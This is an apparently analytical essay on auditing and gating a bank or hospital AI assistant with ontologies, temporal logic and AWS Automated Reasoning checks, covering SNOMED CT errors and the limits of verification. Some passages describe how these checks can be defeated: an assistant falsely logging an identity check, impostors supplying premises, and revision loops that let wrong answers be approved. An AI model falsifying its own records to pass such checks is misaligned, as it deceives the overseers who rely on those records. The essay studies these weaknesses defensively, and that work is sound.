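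The revised query is also harder to compute. Neither half is certain by itself, so the reasoner can't answer the halves separately and combine the results. Even a query with no "or" can require this kind of case analysis. Suppose every refund is either unpaid or paid, and a log shows a refund unpaid at step 0 and paid at step 2, with nothing for step 1. The refund must have been unpaid at one step and paid at the next, but we can't tell whether it became paid at step 1 or step 2.

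### Speed on simulated traffic

Westhofen and colleagues implemented MTCQs in Openllet, an existing reasoner, for languages nearly as expressive as OWL 2. Each conjunctive query must be tree-shaped, so its links can't form a loop. The program translates the negated query into a finite automaton, a set of states and rules for moving between them. It then goes through the data step by step and tracks which states each candidate answer could have reached. A candidate is a certain answer if it can't finish in a state where the negated query holds.

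With 46 individuals, a query with two answer variables has 2,116 candidates, and one with three has 97,336. To reduce the number that need the full method, the program first runs a fast but incomplete pass using Openllet's standard query engine, then applies the full method only to the remaining candidates. On one simulated junction, the fast pass eliminated between 97.9% and 99.7% of candidates, depending on the query. It also found every certain answer there, although it is not guaranteed to do so in general.

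The benchmark used 20 seconds of simulated traffic, at ten steps per second, at a T-junction and at a crossroads, with A.U.T.O. as the ontology. Four queries searched for paths that intersect those of pedestrians or cyclists, vehicles passing parked vehicles, right turns, and lane changes without a signal. The quickest run took 25.54 seconds, longer than the traffic it analysed. Others took minutes or hours, and running time appeared to grow exponentially with the amount of data. The lane-change query exceeded the ten-hour limit on all but the smallest version of the crossroads.

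Westhofen, Jung and Neider, in *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting*, presented a faster method in 2025. It separates what a query requires now from what it requires later. For U, the rule is:

```
Φ U Ψ   becomes   Ψ ∨ (Φ ∧ ○(Φ U Ψ))
```

Either Ψ holds now, or Φ holds now and the whole condition applies again from the next step. The program answers the part about the present, moves forward one step and repeats. It needs no automaton and usually does much less of the case analysis that makes "or" computationally demanding. Some common queries, such as □φ and ♢φ for a single conjunctive query φ, require no case analysis.

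The new program was faster on all 70 benchmarks. The old program couldn't finish three of them in ten hours, while the new one finished them in 3.52, 5.72 and 7.88 hours. On the other 67, the new program was about 19 times faster on average. The speed-up varied widely. At a crossroads with no parked vehicles, the time to search for vehicles passing parked ones fell from 351 seconds to 1.5, but the time to search for lane changes at the T-junction fell only from 3.7 hours to 1.4.

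### Applying the method to an assistant's logs

Westhofen and colleagues mention business process analysis as another possible use of their queries, and an assistant's log would be easier to query than driving data in some ways. The bank already stores amounts and account statuses as exact values, so the queries would need no geometry. A single refund might involve ten individuals over twenty steps, far fewer than in the simulated junctions, and an auditor could examine one case at a time. However, to check a rule that two customers must not use the same identity document, the auditor would have to load many customers together, and the number of candidates would grow quickly.

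The time steps also differ. The simulated recordings have ten steps per second, so a missing step leaves a visible gap. An assistant's log usually gets an entry only when something happens, so if an entry is lost, the steps on either side become adjacent and the reasoner has no empty step to treat as unknown. The bank would have to number its entries to detect the loss. It also has to record the identity check and the payment in separate steps, because the formula ¬Paid(x) U Cleared(x) is satisfied when both first appear in the same step.

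The main limitation is that these queries analyse finished recordings. Westhofen and colleagues deliberately left out live monitoring, and both programs offer only operators that look forward from the start of the recording. The rewriting paper leaves past operators, such as "at the previous step", to future work. An auditor can find out on Tuesday that the assistant paid a refund too early on Monday, but the method can't prevent the payment. Zipfl and colleagues report that real-time processing is a recognised challenge for driving ontologies in general. Some developers respond by loading only the parts of an ontology relevant to the current situation.

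A bank can enforce the refund rule more simply by having the assistant's software store whether the customer has passed the check and having the gate read that fact immediately before paying. The current state then records that the check came first, so the ordinary reasoner is enough. This doesn't work for duties with deadlines. If the bank must send a notice within ten days, no check at the moment of the refund can show that it will. Running the query too early is also misleading, because the method treats the end of the log as the end of time. On day three, a customer whose notice hasn't been sent but isn't due until day ten will be missing from the certain answers, just like a customer whose notice never came.

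Drone recordings also have an advantage over an assistant's log because the camera is independent of the drivers, who mostly don't notice it, whereas an assistant may write part of its own log. Westhofen and colleagues assumed in their 2022 test that the recorded facts were accurate, and the later queries can allow for missing facts but not for false ones. If the language model writes "identity check passed" after a conversation in which no check took place, the reasoner will accept the entry and prove that the refund followed the rule.

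## Why a consistent ontology can still be wrong: the medical terminology SNOMED CT

A false axiom can lead to wrong verdicts on every case it covers, however well the reasoner works, whereas a false log entry can lead to a wrong verdict on one refund. SNOMED CT, a very large medical ontology, offers good evidence on this problem because researchers have been looking for mistakes in it for more than twenty years.

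### Three tests

We can ask whether an ontology's axioms contradict one another, whether they entail what their authors expect, and whether they are true of the domain.

A reasoner can check an ontology for contradictions by itself, but it needs a list of the authors' expectations to check those too. Suppose an employee types 1,000 instead of 100 in the bank's definition of a small refund. The ontology is still consistent. But if the bank keeps a file of test cases, and one requires that a refund of 250 euros never be provable as a permitted action, running the reasoner on that file will expose the error.

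Neither check catches a false belief that the authors share. Suppose the bank texts a code to a customer's phone and treats anyone who enters it as verified:

```
∃entered.PhoneCode ⊑ VerifiedCustomer
```

The staff's test cases will all be consistent with this axiom, because the staff wrote them with the same belief. But a thief who has taken over Ana's phone number can also enter the code, and the reasoner will then prove that the thief's small refund is permitted. Fidelity, the match between the axioms and the domain, depends here on how easily a thief can take over a phone number, which the ontology doesn't describe.

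### Stated definitions and inferred links

SNOMED CT gives hospitals standard codes for diagnoses, operations, body parts, drugs and much else. *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* traces it to a list of pathology terms that the College of American Pathologists published in 1965. The first version under the present name appeared in 2002. More than 80 countries now use it, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026). The US edition of September 2023 contained 370,014 concepts (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*).

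The authors of SNOMED CT write its definitions in a logic of the EL family. López-García and Schulz (2016), in *Structural Patterns under X-Rays*, give the example of a kidney neoplasm, an abnormal growth in the kidney:

```
NeoplasmOfKidney ≡ NeoplasticDisease
                   ⊓ ∃findingSite.KidneyStructure
                   ⊓ ∃associatedMorphology.Neoplasm
```

No author has to state that this is a kidney disease. If KidneyDisease means a disease whose finding site is a kidney structure, and every neoplastic disease is a disease, a reasoner can infer it:

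1. A kidney neoplasm is a neoplastic disease, so it is a disease.
2. Its finding site is a kidney structure.
3. It therefore meets the definition of KidneyDisease.

The reasoner adds this subtype link to the hierarchy. Applications normally use the resulting "inferred" version, not the "stated" version that SNOMED CT's editors wrote. A doctor's search for patients with kidney disease then also returns patients with kidney neoplasms.

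Such inferences need full definitions, and many concepts lack them. *Investigating subsumption in SNOMED CT* (Bodenreider, Smith and colleagues, 2007) examined 377,681 links between a concept and its immediate parent in the January 2004 release. For 193,957 of them, or 51%, the child's description contained nothing to distinguish it from the parent. (The paper's summary gives 51% as a share of concepts, and López-García and Schulz repeat this, but it is a share of links.) The share was 100% for organisms and substances, 24% for disorders and 23% for procedures. One of the disorders was bullous lichen planus, a blistering form of the skin disease lichen planus. Its description didn't mention blisters, so a reasoner could not infer from it that this is a blistering disease.

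### Why the reasoner finds no contradiction

The January 2015 release contained no disjointness axioms, which state that two concepts have no members in common, as the bank's third axiom does for refunds and investment advice. López-García and Schulz point out that no stated link could therefore be inconsistent. Suppose a world contains a single object, which belongs to every concept and is linked to itself by every role. Any axiom C ⊑ D in which C and D use only ⊓ and ∃ then holds, because the object belongs to both sides. This world is absurd, since one thing is a kidney, a tumour and an operation all at once, but it satisfies the axioms and so counts as a model, which is enough to make the ontology consistent.

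Disjointness axioms would help catch some errors. Wei and Bodenreider (2010), in *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance*, note that if SNOMED CT stated that no procedure is a body structure, a reasoner could detect any concept placed under both. But editors could not declare all the main branches disjoint, because some concepts belong to two of them. López-García and Schulz counted eleven that were both physical objects and pharmaceutical products, including a bandage containing the clotting agent thrombin.

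Disjointness axioms also don't reveal missing links. If the axioms don't entail that osteoarthritis of the knee is a kind of arthritis of the knee, a reasoner treats the question as open. A link that points the wrong way doesn't necessarily cause a contradiction either. In the 2023 edition, toxic encephalopathy, a brain disorder, was a subtype of toxic metabolic encephalopathy, but experts judged that the link should be reversed. If an editor added the correct link but didn't delete the wrong one, the reasoner would infer that the two names refer to the same disease.

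Errors can also come from combining axioms that each look sensible. In SNOMED CT, "kidney structure" means the kidney or any part of it, so a disease of part of the kidney counts as a kidney disease. Similarly, a finger structure is an upper limb structure, so a reasoner correctly infers that a finger injury is an upper limb injury. But if an author defines amputation of the upper limb as an amputation whose site is an upper limb structure, the reasoner will infer that everyone who has had a finger amputated has had an upper limb amputated.

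Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011), in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, found real examples of this in SNOMED CT. It placed arteries of the foot in the abdomen and classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen. It did not classify myocardial infarction (heart attack) as ischaemic heart disease, the group of conditions in which the heart gets too little blood.

### How researchers found the errors

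Many methods start from the names of concepts, which mean nothing to a reasoner. Hao and colleagues collected the missing links from six of their group's earlier studies:

| What the method used | Release | Missing links confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns in irregular parts of the hierarchy | September 2015 | 59 |
| Irregular parts of the hierarchy, with more information about words | September 2017 | 185 |
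| Names whose words and phrases include those of another name | September 2017 | 90 |
| Replacing a phrase in a name with a more general one | September 2019 | 173 |
| A neural network using names, hierarchy and definitions | September 2019 | 216 |
| Replacing part of a name, guided by existing links | March 2022 | 89 |

The "irregular parts" are places where two concepts share several descendants, none of which is an ancestor of all the others. This often means a link or an intermediate concept is missing.

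Each method produced a large pool of candidates. One or two experts, either physicians or terminology specialists, then judged a random sample. Where there were two, both had to agree. In the study of the March 2022 release, the method proposed 3,228 links, and the expert confirmed 89 of the 100 sampled. At that rate, nearly 2,900 of the proposed links were missing from SNOMED CT.

Bodenreider and colleagues treated any concept with only one child as suspicious. For example, the only child of "congenital absence of liver" was "congenital absence of lobe of liver", but the parent's listed synonyms showed that it meant total absence. SNOMED CT therefore classified a baby born without one lobe of the liver as having no liver at all.

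López-García and Schulz found 261 definitions whose structure no other concept shared. Two of these were for causes of death, and similar concepts followed yet other patterns. Death by fire had fire as its "causative agent", death from overwork was "associated with" overwork, and death by electrocution was "due to" exposure to electric current. Death due to radiotherapy toxicity had no stated cause. A search that uses only one of these roles will miss some of the deaths. In *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT*, Mikroyannidi, Stevens and colleagues (2012) used a program to group concepts with similar axioms and compared the groups with SNOMED CT's technical guide. In the worst of the three modules they tested, only 5% of the axioms followed the expected pattern.

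Whole concepts can be missing too. *Logical definition-based identification of potential missing concepts in SNOMED CT* combined existing definitions to form new ones and used a text-summarisation model to name them. This produced 23,031 candidates, of which 2,312 appear in other medical sources or in a newer release.

All these methods rely on people to decide what counts as an error, which can be difficult. *FEDRR*, a paper on redundant links, describes a link that places dislocation of both hips at birth under dislocation of the right hip. The paper calls this "most likely in error" because the right-hip concept should exclude the left. But a baby with two dislocated hips has a dislocated right hip, and a definition using ∃ would support the link. The link is correct if the right-hip concept's name means "at least the right hip", and wrong if it means "only the right hip".

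### The effect on searches for patients

Hao and colleagues measured how much these errors matter in practice. Of the 812 missing links in the table, they removed 368 that were in SNOMED CT by September 2023, either directly or through other concepts. They then kept only links between clinical findings or between procedures, which left 407. They also used 48 links that a physician had confirmed as wrong in an earlier study and that were still present.

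The data included 567 million diagnosis records from more than 700 US hospitals and 7,000 clinics, covering about 7 million people who had been tested for COVID-19 or diagnosed with it or another acute respiratory illness. A search for a concept returns every patient with that diagnosis or any of its subtypes. Missing subtype links therefore reduce recall, the share of patients with the diagnosis that the search finds, while wrong links reduce precision, the share of patients found who have the diagnosis.

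| Search | Type of error | Patients found | Right number | Recall or precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of lesion | missing link | 2,165 | 1,605,587 | 0.1% |
| Arthritis of knee | missing link | 47,552 | 660,907 | 7% |
| Peptic ulcer without bleeding or perforation | missing link | 24,122 | 100,349 | 24% |
| Cerebellar gait | missing link | 33,246 | 33,249 | 99.99% |
| Dissecting aneurysm of cerebral artery | wrong link | 345 | 5 | 1% |
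| Toxic metabolic encephalopathy | wrong link | 192,904 | 153,319 | 79% |
| Closed wound of head | wrong link | 201,061 | 193,926 | 96% |

The knee search misses 613,355 patients because SNOMED CT did not list osteoarthritis of the knee as a subtype of arthritis of the knee. With the missing link for cerebellar gait, an unsteady walk caused by damage to part of the brain, a search misses three. These rows come from the ten examples of each type that Hao and colleagues chose to print, so they show the range of effects but not the typical size. For 16 of the 48 wrong links, the searches returned no patients.

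Broader searches miss a smaller share of patients. Hao and colleagues also averaged recall over each affected concept and all the concepts above it. For arthritis of the knee, this average was 87%, because searches for broader groups of diseases still find many of the missed patients through other links. When they pooled the patients from all these searches, which gives more weight to searches with more patients, recall was 97%.

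They report that the reductions in recall and precision were statistically significant (p < 0.001), also when they picked links at random to treat as missing or wrong. This adds little, because the tests checked only whether the median was below 100%, and neither measure can exceed 100%.

### An assistant that relies on the terminology

Suppose a hospital lets an assistant send an exercise leaflet to any patient who has arthritis of the knee, and its gate releases the leaflet only if a reasoner can prove from SNOMED CT that the patient has it. With the September 2023 edition, a patient whose only relevant diagnosis is osteoarthritis of the knee would get no leaflet, because the axioms don't imply that osteoarthritis of the knee is a kind of arthritis of the knee. If the hospital instead blocked only what the reasoner could prove to be forbidden, the same gap in the axioms would let forbidden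 advice through. An incomplete reasoner can cause the same failure, but the reasoner here is complete.

A wrong link is more dangerous for a gate that requires proof of permission, because it lets the reasoner prove that actions the gate should block are permitted. If the hospital allowed a message about dissecting aneurysms of the cerebral arteries, the reasoner would prove that 345 people in Hao and colleagues' data could receive it, although only five should. Ileri and colleagues' verified reasoner would not prevent this, since each proof would be valid. An auditor who rechecked every step would miss the error unless they also questioned the axiom.

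Without disjointness axioms, the assistant can also never definitively refuse a request. If the hospital writes its own rules in the same style, with only ⊓ and ∃, every request belongs to PermittedAction in the one-object world described above, so a reasoner can never prove that a request is excluded. Every request will be either permitted or undetermined. To allow definitive refusals, the hospital would have to add disjointness axioms of its own.

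It would also have to check that each concept suits the rule that uses it. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* warns that a researcher or clinician defining a group of patients with diabetes may disagree with how the hierarchy classifies gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy. A hospital might want its assistant to offer diet advice to patients with gestational diabetes and to those with other forms of diabetes, but reminders about lifelong treatment only to the second group. Classifying gestational diabetes as a subtype of diabetes would then suit the diet rule but not the reminder rule.

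### Finding and repairing errors

Defenders of formal ontologies can reply that people can at least find and correct explicit errors. In an example from Wei and Bodenreider, an expert noticed that "specimen obtained by amputation" and "surgical excision sample" were side by side in the hierarchy, although amputation is a kind of excision. The reasoner hadn't placed the first under the second because the ontology didn't class amputation as a kind of excision. Wei and Bodenreider added Amputation ⊑ Excision to their copy and reran the reasoner, which took about 17 minutes. It then placed the specimens correctly, without any change to their definitions.

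A false axiom spreads in the same way, which is why Rector and colleagues call description logic "both part of the problem and part of the solution". They recommend tracing each error to its root cause and keeping a set of test cases that covers every known problem, including unintended effects of repairs. Their study took less than three person-months. They estimated that a small team with better tools would need less than two years to thoroughly check the concepts that clinicians use most.

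Counting errors requires some agreement about what to call them. Lee and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of SNOMED CT and found a confusing variety of terms. Their framework sorts errors by eight quality factors and by the part of the terminology affected. It also separates errors of commission, where something is present that shouldn't be, from errors of omission, where something is absent. The bank could use the same factors:

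| Quality factor | Type of error | Possible case in the bank's ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | either | "Verified" could mean verified today or at any time |
| Conciseness | commission | Refund and Reimbursement are two concepts for one thing |
| Consistency | either | Definitions of card refunds mention a requester, but those of cash refunds don't |
| Correctness | commission | Anyone who enters a phone code is a verified customer |
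| Domain coverage | omission | There is no concept for a waived fee |
| Completeness | omission | The definition of SmallRefund has no limit |
| Currency | commission | The limit is still 100 after the bank has raised it |
| Conformance | commission | An author used ⊑ where the bank's style guide requires ≡ |

"Consistency" here means that similar things have similar definitions, not that the axioms have a model.

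Lee examined 58 concepts for CT scans in the Canadian edition and found a possible problem in 38. Lee and both coauthors then independently classified ten of the problems and initially agreed on six. In some of the other four, a concept had been marked as only partly defined although its description was complete. One reviewer called this a failure of correctness, another a failure of consistency and the third a failure of conformance, before they settled on conformance. They were using their own framework, so other reviewers might well agree less often.

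SNOMED CT's editors do make repairs. By December 2025, they had withdrawn 38,888 concepts from the international edition as duplicates and 32,800 as ambiguous. The 368 links that Hao and colleagues removed are also encouraging, but they are less than half of the 812, and the experts had confirmed all of them in releases at least eighteen months old.

Nobody knows how many errors remain, because each method detects only certain kinds of error. For example, comparing names can suggest that osteoarthritis of the knee is a kind of arthritis of the knee, but it is much less likely to suggest that myocardial infarction is a kind of ischaemic heart disease, because those names share no words.

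A bank's ontology would be far smaller than SNOMED CT, and its staff could read every axiom. But it would probably be private, so outside researchers would not spend years auditing it, and the bank would learn about many of its errors from the assistant's mistakes. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund is likely to complain, which may lead the bank to a missing link in the ontology. The bank is less likely to hear about a refund wrongly paid to a thief, who won't report it.

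## Translating an assistant's words into logic

A reasoner can check an English sentence only after a person or program has translated it into formulas. Suppose the bank has corrected every axiom, and the assistant writes to Ana, "Your 80-euro refund is within our limit and will arrive on Friday." The first half can become SmallRefund(r1), which the reasoner can prove. The second half can't be translated because the ontology has no vocabulary for delivery dates. If the software marks the whole message as verified, Ana will rely on a date that nobody checked.

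The translator can also produce the wrong formula. "We can't refund more than 80 euros" states a limit, but a translator might record it as amount(r1, 80), a fact about Ana's refund. Even if the reasoner correctly proves that a formula follows from the ontology, the proof supports the assistant's sentence only if the formula and the sentence mean the same thing.

### Correcting an answer until it fits the ontology

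Monti, Kutz and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies*, propose a way to connect a language model to a description-logic ontology:

1. The model answers a prompt, which asks for a short answer in simple terms that the ontology contains.
2. A program called a formulizer translates the answer into description logic.
3. A reasoner tests whether the ontology is still consistent when the translation is added.
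4. If it isn't, the software looks for an explanation, such as a minimal inconsistent set. This is a set of statements that contradict one another but would be consistent without any one of them.
5. A program called a verbalizer turns the negation of that set into English, and the software sends it to the model as an objection. The model answers again.

Suppose the assistant tells Ana that her request for 250 euros, r4, is permitted. If the bank has declared amount functional, the minimal inconsistent set is:

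```
PermittedAction(r4)
PermittedAction ≡ SmallRefund ⊓ ∃requestedBy.VerifiedCustomer
SmallRefund ≡ Refund ⊓ ∃amount.[≤ 100]
amount is functional
amount(r4, 250)
```

The first line is the assistant's claim, and the others come from the bank. The negation of the set means only that at least one of the five lines is false, so the objection should also specify which one the model should give up. Monti and colleagues allow for this by letting the new prompt state that certain facts must be accepted or rejected, or suggest a weaker claim.

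A consistency test is too lenient for a bank, though, because it accepts claims that the ontology neither proves nor rules out. If the assistant tells Bo, "You're already verified", the answer passes because its translation, VerifiedCustomer(bo), contradicts nothing in the records. The bank should instead accept a claim only if the ontology entails it. It must also delete the claim after testing it, because if VerifiedCustomer(bo) stayed in the ABox, the reasoner would prove that Bo's refund is permitted.

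Monti and colleagues call their paper a preliminary roadmap, and it reports no experiments. They worried that the model might not understand the objection, since the language models of 2024 handled logic poorly, especially negation. Current models are much better at this, but the formulizer is still a problem. One option is controlled English, a restricted English that programs can convert into OWL and back. Few customers would enjoy chatting in it, and if the assistant rephrased a checked answer in ordinary English, the new wording would be unchecked.

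### Amazon's rules and variables

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tests chatbot answers against a company's policy. It is a useful comparison because companies already use it, although its policies are not description-logic ontologies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that a policy consists of variables and rules. One example concerns parental leave:

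```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The operators come first, so this means that if an employee is full-time and has worked there for more than 12 months, they are eligible. An SMT solver does the reasoning by searching for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions.

Customers upload a document, such as a staff handbook, and a language model extracts a policy from it, so they don't have to write the rules themselves. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes the process. The model works through the document in pieces and turns each suitable statement into variables and rules. The software then merges variables with similar descriptions and combines the pieces. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, far more than most reviewers could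 keep in mind at once.

To help with the review, the service produces a fidelity report. It splits the document into numbered single facts and links every rule and variable to the facts that support it. A coverage score from 0 to 1 measures how much of the document the policy represents, and an accuracy score measures how closely the rules match it. The links are probably more useful than the scores, because a lawyer with no training in logic can use them to compare a rule with the sentence it came from. "Fidelity" here means only a match with the document, so if the bank's handbook wrongly treats a phone code as proof of identity, a perfect extraction will preserve the mistake.

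The service also offers two kinds of test. In the first, the solver generates a combination of values, such as a part-time employee who is eligible for leave, and the user decides whether the policy should allow it. This test involves no translation, so a wrong result must come from the rules. In the second, the user enters a sample question and answer with the expected verdict, which also tests the translation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that revises a policy until it passes such tests. This saves work, but a wrong rule can remain if no test covers it.

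An and colleagues found one such mistake in a policy extracted from Ryanair's refund rules. Under the first rule in the document, passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund. A later list of exceptions includes passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The extracted policy contained both rules but didn't treat the second as an exception to the first, so passengers who were refused boarding were both eligible and ineligible. The checker reported the contradiction and identified the two rules. Other problems required a decision from the airline. For example, the document didn't make clear whether a passenger delayed by five hours could travel anyway and still claim a refund.

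### From a conversation to a verdict

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises and claims. If an employee has worked full-time for 18 months and the chatbot confirms that they can take parental leave, the premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18. The claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The solver then compares these with the policy and returns a finding:

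| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | the claim follows from the policy and the premises |
| Invalid | the claim contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | the claim could be true or false |
| Impossible | the premises contradict the policy, or the policy contradicts itself |
| Translation ambiguous | too few of the translations agree |
| No translations | some or all of the text doesn't fit the policy's variables |
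| Too complex | the text or the reasoning exceeds the service's limits |

The first three findings correspond to the permitted, excluded and undetermined verdicts for the bank's requests. A satisfiable finding comes with two scenarios, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, so the chatbot can work out what to ask.

In An and colleagues' main example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly answers that this is not enough. Admission normally comes to $35.75 after the senior discount, a processing fee and tax. But the park also sells $1 credits for 60 cents each. Using them reduces the discount, but a senior who buys 15 pays only $35.34 in total. The solver found this option, while two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

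Even here, the solver's verdict depends on how the translator read one phrase. The park's policy applies a 10% tax to "the final expense", which An and colleagues interpret as the cash payment plus the price of the credits. If the tax applied to the full admission fee instead, with the other rules unchanged, the visitor would need $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver can't determine which reading the park intended.

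The service measures confidence by the share of translations that agree in meaning. AWS lets customers set the minimum share. An and colleagues require all three translations to agree by default. Comparing translations can expose an ambiguous sentence, but three models can also make the same mistake. AWS advises customers to describe each variable in detail. For example, the description "How long the employee has worked" doesn't specify that two years should be converted into 24 months.

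### What a valid finding leaves out

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* illustrates a limit of the service with the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may find the claim valid. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, so an application has to check that list as well as the verdict.

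The service also ignores text unrelated to the policy. If the bank's assistant correctly explains a refund and then recommends a fund, a service checking against a refund policy may return a valid finding for the explanation without flagging the recommendation. AWS tells customers to use a separate filter for off-topic answers.

The service also does not detect manipulated input. It checks whatever text it receives, so if an impostor writes "I have already passed the identity check", a translator may record that as a premise. It then follows from the policy that the impostor can have a refund, so the bank would have to check the premises against its own records.

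The checks return findings but don't block answers, so the bank's own software has to decide whether to send an answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for more information.

Long answers make all this harder, because each statement is another chance for a translation error. Suppose an answer contains 20 statements, and the translator gets each one right with an independent probability of 0.98. The probability that all 20 are right is:

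```
0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67
```

So about one answer in three contains a translation error. To get all 20 statements right 99% of the time, the translator would need to be right about 99.95% of the time on each one. These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors tend to occur together, perhaps because one vague variable affects many statements, more answers will be free of errors. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the probability that an answer has no errors can be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

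Monti and colleagues cite a similar argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun about the words of an answer: if each has probability p of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, applied the idea to agents in December 2026. As Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, Garman said that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success. (The exact figure is closer to 37%.)

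### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", meaning large language models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure the following June. The 2025 announcement doesn't explain how AWS measured it. The closest match in An and colleagues' paper is 99.4%, for a quantity they call soundness:

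```
soundness = 1 − (incorrect answers approved ÷ all answers checked)
```

This isn't soundness in the logician's sense, and it isn't accuracy in the usual sense either. An and colleagues used 563 questions with answers, based on 59 documents. They created most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a necessary condition. The service checked each answer three times, with these results:

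| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect answers | 10 | 548 |

The service wrongly approved ten answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%, but a program that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. The service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its verdict was right in 42.4% of all decisions. Of the 179 answers it approved, about one in 18 was incorrect.

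An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives cautious systems higher scores, and they report the other figures too. They argue that a wrong approval can harm a customer, whereas an unnecessary rejection only means that the chatbot tries again or a person takes over. That is a sensible priority for a bank's gate. But a buyer who reads that the service detects correct responses with 99% accuracy will expect it to recognise nearly all of them, and in this test it missed six out of seven.

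The formal checker's approvals were more reliable than an ordinary language model's, but by less than the mathematics might suggest. When three runs of the model acted as judges and all had to agree, they approved 366 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones. About 7.6% of their approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% for the formal checker.

With a single translation, the service approved 317 correct answers and 27 incorrect ones. Requiring three translations to agree reduced the incorrect approvals to ten, but it should have removed nearly all of them if the translators made independent mistakes. Some of the ten may have come from mistakes the translators shared, and others from the extracted rules, which nobody had reviewed for this test.

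Human review improved the Ryanair policy. After several hours of corrections, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect answers, down from two. The test set was small, and the reviewers had used some of its questions while making their corrections.

An and colleagues also tested a loop much like the one Monti and colleagues proposed. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the service approved rose from 9% to 46% after a language model revised the answers up to three times using the findings. But repeated attempts also give an incorrect answer more chances to be approved. In a separate test with up to ten revisions, the service approved an answer to one of 14 questions that the documents didn't answer. The other methods approved answers to between 9 and 14 of them.

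*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) instead puts the extracted rules in the language model's prompt as guidance, which raised factual correctness on financial questions by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. This avoids translating the answer into logic, but no solver proves that the answer follows the rules.

### Which rules suit which language

The bank could write its refund policy in either form, but some parts are easier in one than in the other.

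| What the bank wants to state | Rules and variables | OWL 2 ontology |
|---|---|---|
| A refund can't exceed the original charge | compare two variables | no standard way |
| A refund has only one amount | automatic, since a variable has one value | declare amount functional |
| The same limit applies to every refund in a case | a set of variables for each refund | one axiom for all refunds |
| A verified customer requested the refund | a true-or-false variable | ∃requestedBy.VerifiedCustomer |

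Although the rules are better at arithmetic, the ontology is better at describing several things and the relations between them. Suppose Ana asks about two refunds, of 80 and 40 euros. A policy with one refundAmount variable can't represent both, but an ontology can give each refund its own name. If she then writes "Please cancel the smaller one", the translator has to identify the right refund. Representing more of the conversation therefore gives the translator more chances to make mistakes.

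Both forms share the trap of stating only one direction of a definition. AWS recommends writing most rules as "if … then", so the bank might write:

```
(=> (and (<= refundAmount 100) isVerified) refundPermitted)
```

If the assistant tells Ana that her 250-euro refund is permitted, the finding will be satisfiable rather than invalid, because the rule doesn't cover refunds above 100 euros. The bank needs a second rule stating that those refunds are not permitted.

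### Ambiguous instructions and missing words

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, studied translation into linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "until" and "eventually" and was used earlier for the bank's logs. Before testing their own program, they examined four datasets of English sentences paired with supposedly correct formulas, and removed up to 48.43% of the entries. Only 60 of the removed entries were ambiguous about time. Another 76 also appeared in the training data, and 18 had formulas that were wrong, trivial or unsuitable for finite recordings.

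One of the ambiguous entries tells a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. The dataset's formula lets the robot visit the second place beforehand as well, but Saha and colleagues think that "first" rules this out. The bank's instruction "First clear the refund, then pay it" has the same two readings:

```
loose     ♢(Cleared ∧ ♢Paid)
strict    (¬Paid U Cleared) ∧ ♢Paid
```

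If the assistant pays Ana's refund at two o'clock and checks her identity at three, the loose formula holds because the refund still counts as paid at three, but the strict formula does not hold. A manager who has approved only the English sentence hasn't chosen between the two formulas.

Saha and colleagues' program, NeuroSTAR, looks for such differences. It collects four candidate formulas from language models and computes sequences of events that some of the formulas allow and others rule out. A language model then checks whether each sequence fits the English, and the program uses the results to improve the candidates. For the bank, one such sequence would be a payment followed by an identity check, which any employee could judge without reading a formula. On the two datasets with the ambiguous entries removed, NeuroSTAR got 96.4% and 100% of the formulas right, against 93.4% and 97.4%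 for simple prompting with examples. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that repeated translation also exposes hidden ambiguity in medical-device requirements.

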